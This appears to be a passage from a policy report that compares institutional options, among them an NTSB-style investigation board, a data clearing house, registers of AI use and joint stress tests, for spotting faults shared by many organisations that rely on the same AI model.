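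### An independent investigation board

An investigation board finds out why something failed but does not punish anyone. In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

The NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence but cannot order them to change anything. It makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to any addressed to it. US law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know. Because the NTSB is separate from the aviation regulator, it can criticise that regulator's decisions. An AI board would need the same freedom if a regulator had approved the model that failed.

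Such a board would be much less useful for noticing a fault. An airliner crash is obvious, but nobody in the invented case knows there is anything to investigate. The law could let the board open an inquiry whenever two regulators report similar faults in products that share a model, but someone would first have to compare the regulators' reports.

The US has tried a board of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together government officials and industry experts. Its first review, in 2022, examined the Log4j flaw. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were studying Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. A board with its own statute and budget, and fixed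 terms for its members, would be harder for a government to disband.

### A clearing house for developers, insurers and supervisors

A clearing house collects records from many organisations, matches them and sends back the results. An AI clearing house could collect counts of customers by model version, sector and country from developers and cloud companies, incident reports from supervisors, and claims data from insurers. This would combine Stein and Dunlop's proposal for reporting deployment data with Trout and colleagues' plan to give insurers usage data.

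In the invented case, the filter's supplier would send the clearing house a short note to report that version 12 confuses minutes and hours. The clearing house would forward it to every registered user of version 12 without revealing who wrote it. The triage company would know that same day what to check, even though neither company had heard of the other.

Competing airlines already share safety data. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has combined records from US airlines and other sources so that analysts can look for hazards across the industry. Airlines take part because the authorities agree not to use the data to punish them, and taking part lets them compare their own results with everyone else's. In 2021, several cyber insurers set up a similar venture, CyberAcuView, to pool data on losses.

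A clearing house would have its own problems. A database showing which banks and hospitals depend on which model would help an attacker choose a target. The clearing house could reduce that risk by storing only customer counts and leaving the names with suppliers, who would forward any warnings. If members funded it, its staff might hesitate to publish a finding that would cost a member sales. It also could not force anyone to act, so a developer could ignore a warning that its model was failing in three industries.

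### Comparing the options

The entries below assume governments set up each option in its most plausible form. The costs are rough judgements, except for the NTSB's budget.

| Option | Sight across firms | Measuring dependence | Mandate to look | Power to act | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International board | Only what national authorities send | Could agree common methods | Global, but aimed at major crises | None unless states grant it | Depends on governments and companies | Low for the board, higher for its members |
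| Wider remit for financial authorities | Good in finance, poor elsewhere without new rights | Long experience of stress tests | Needs new law outside finance | Strong over banks and their critical suppliers | High in many countries | Moderate, as staff and systems exist |
| Unit in an AI regulator | Good view of developers, weak view of deployers | Can test versions and compare models | Can cover every sector | Strong over developers | At risk where the government promotes AI | Several million dollars a year, plus data collection |
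| Investigation board | Detailed, but only for known failures | Explains one failure at a time | Can cover every sector | Can demand evidence and recommend changes | Highest, if it has its own statute | High at full size: the NTSB costs about $140 million a year |
| Clearing house | Widest, if everyone has to contribute | Can count users and match reports | Depends on its members or on new law | Can only warn | At risk if members fund and run it | Moderate, mostly for contributors |

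A clearing house could find the hospitals and banks that share a fault, and an AI regulator could make the developer correct it. Together they would come close to meeting all four requirements, though a government could still put pressure on both. An investigation board could limit that problem by examining after a serious failure whether either body had missed or ignored the signs.

The international board would add less at first, because it depends on national data that hardly anyone collects. It would become more useful once several countries collected that data, since a developer's customers are rarely all in one country.

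### One responsible body or several that share

The 2008 financial crisis supports the case for one responsible body, because it built up with no single authority in charge of the whole problem. If one body has the duty to look for shared faults, parliament and the public know whom to question when it misses one. A single body also makes data sharing simpler. Ten authorities need 45 separate arrangements to exchange data with one another, but only ten if they all send their data to one place.

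On the other hand, a single body can have blind spots, and several bodies that look in different ways may catch more. Suppose three authorities each have a 40% chance of noticing a shared fault. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But if all three rely on incident forms with no field for the model, they will tend to miss the same faults, just as AI models with a shared weakness tend to fail together. The true probability will then be closer to 40%.

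Watchers may also put in less effort if each assumes that another is looking. If that cuts each one's chance of noticing a risk to 20%, three watchers have a combined chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even if they are fully independent. One body that takes the job seriously and has a 60% chance would do better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why extra watchers help only if they have different information and still feel responsible.

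A duty to share would not have solved the invented case on its own. The banking supervisors could have sent their files on the fraud filter to the medical-device authorities, who would have had no reason to read about rejected card payments. Voluntary cooperation can also leave out the relevant sector. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum includes the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, but not the one for medical devices.

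The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which one body must compare records from every sector and the others must send it a few fixed fields automatically. Sector regulators would keep their powers, because a health regulator is better at judging whether a ranking was wrong and a banking supervisor is better at judging a rejected payment. The EU already does something similar for medical devices. The responsible body could publish its methods and let outside researchers search the same data under confidentiality rules, to keep some of the benefits of having several watchers.

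In the EU, the AI Office is the natural choice because the Commission will receive reports about both models and high-risk products. In the US, the choice depends on which plan Congress passes, if any. The UK has no AI regulator, so the government would have to give the duty to an existing body, and the AI Security Institute would need new legal powers.

### Registers of use and joint stress tests

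Whoever gets the job will need to know which organisations depend on which models. A register of use would record each important deployment, including its purpose, the model and version, the companies between the user and the developer, and the planned backup. If it covered 20,000 organisations and each spent 20 hours a year on it at €50 an hour, it would cost them €20 million a year in total. Governments could limit the cost by including only uses whose failure could injure people or interrupt an essential service.

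The register would also need a standard name for each model. Otherwise, one firm might enter "version 12" and another the brand name of the product that contains it, and an analyst would count two models. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to it, partly because records identified its subsidiaries inconsistently. The G20 then backed the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that refers to the same company in every country. AI models would need a similar code, with a new one for each version.

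A register would also help check whether policies that aim for variety achieve it. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, argues that governments should buy a mix of AI systems and compare their answers before important decisions. The proposal is modeled on a US Defense Department policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required at least two plants to be able to make critical electronic parts. A second AI model is a weaker safeguard than a second factory, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Without a register, an agency might not know that its two suppliers had built on the same model.

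Joint stress tests could show what happens when many organisations respond to a fault at once. Suppose all forty banks plan to switch to the same rival model if version 12 fails. Each sends 1 million requests a day, and the rival has spare capacity for 15 million. Every bank could test its own switch successfully, yet if they all switched on the same day, 25 million of their 40 million daily requests would go unanswered.

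In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock, then compared their answers to see how their reactions would interact. Some firms expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them. A similar exercise for AI could include hospitals and cloud companies, and ask each what it would do if a model it relied on kept running but gave wrong answers for a week.
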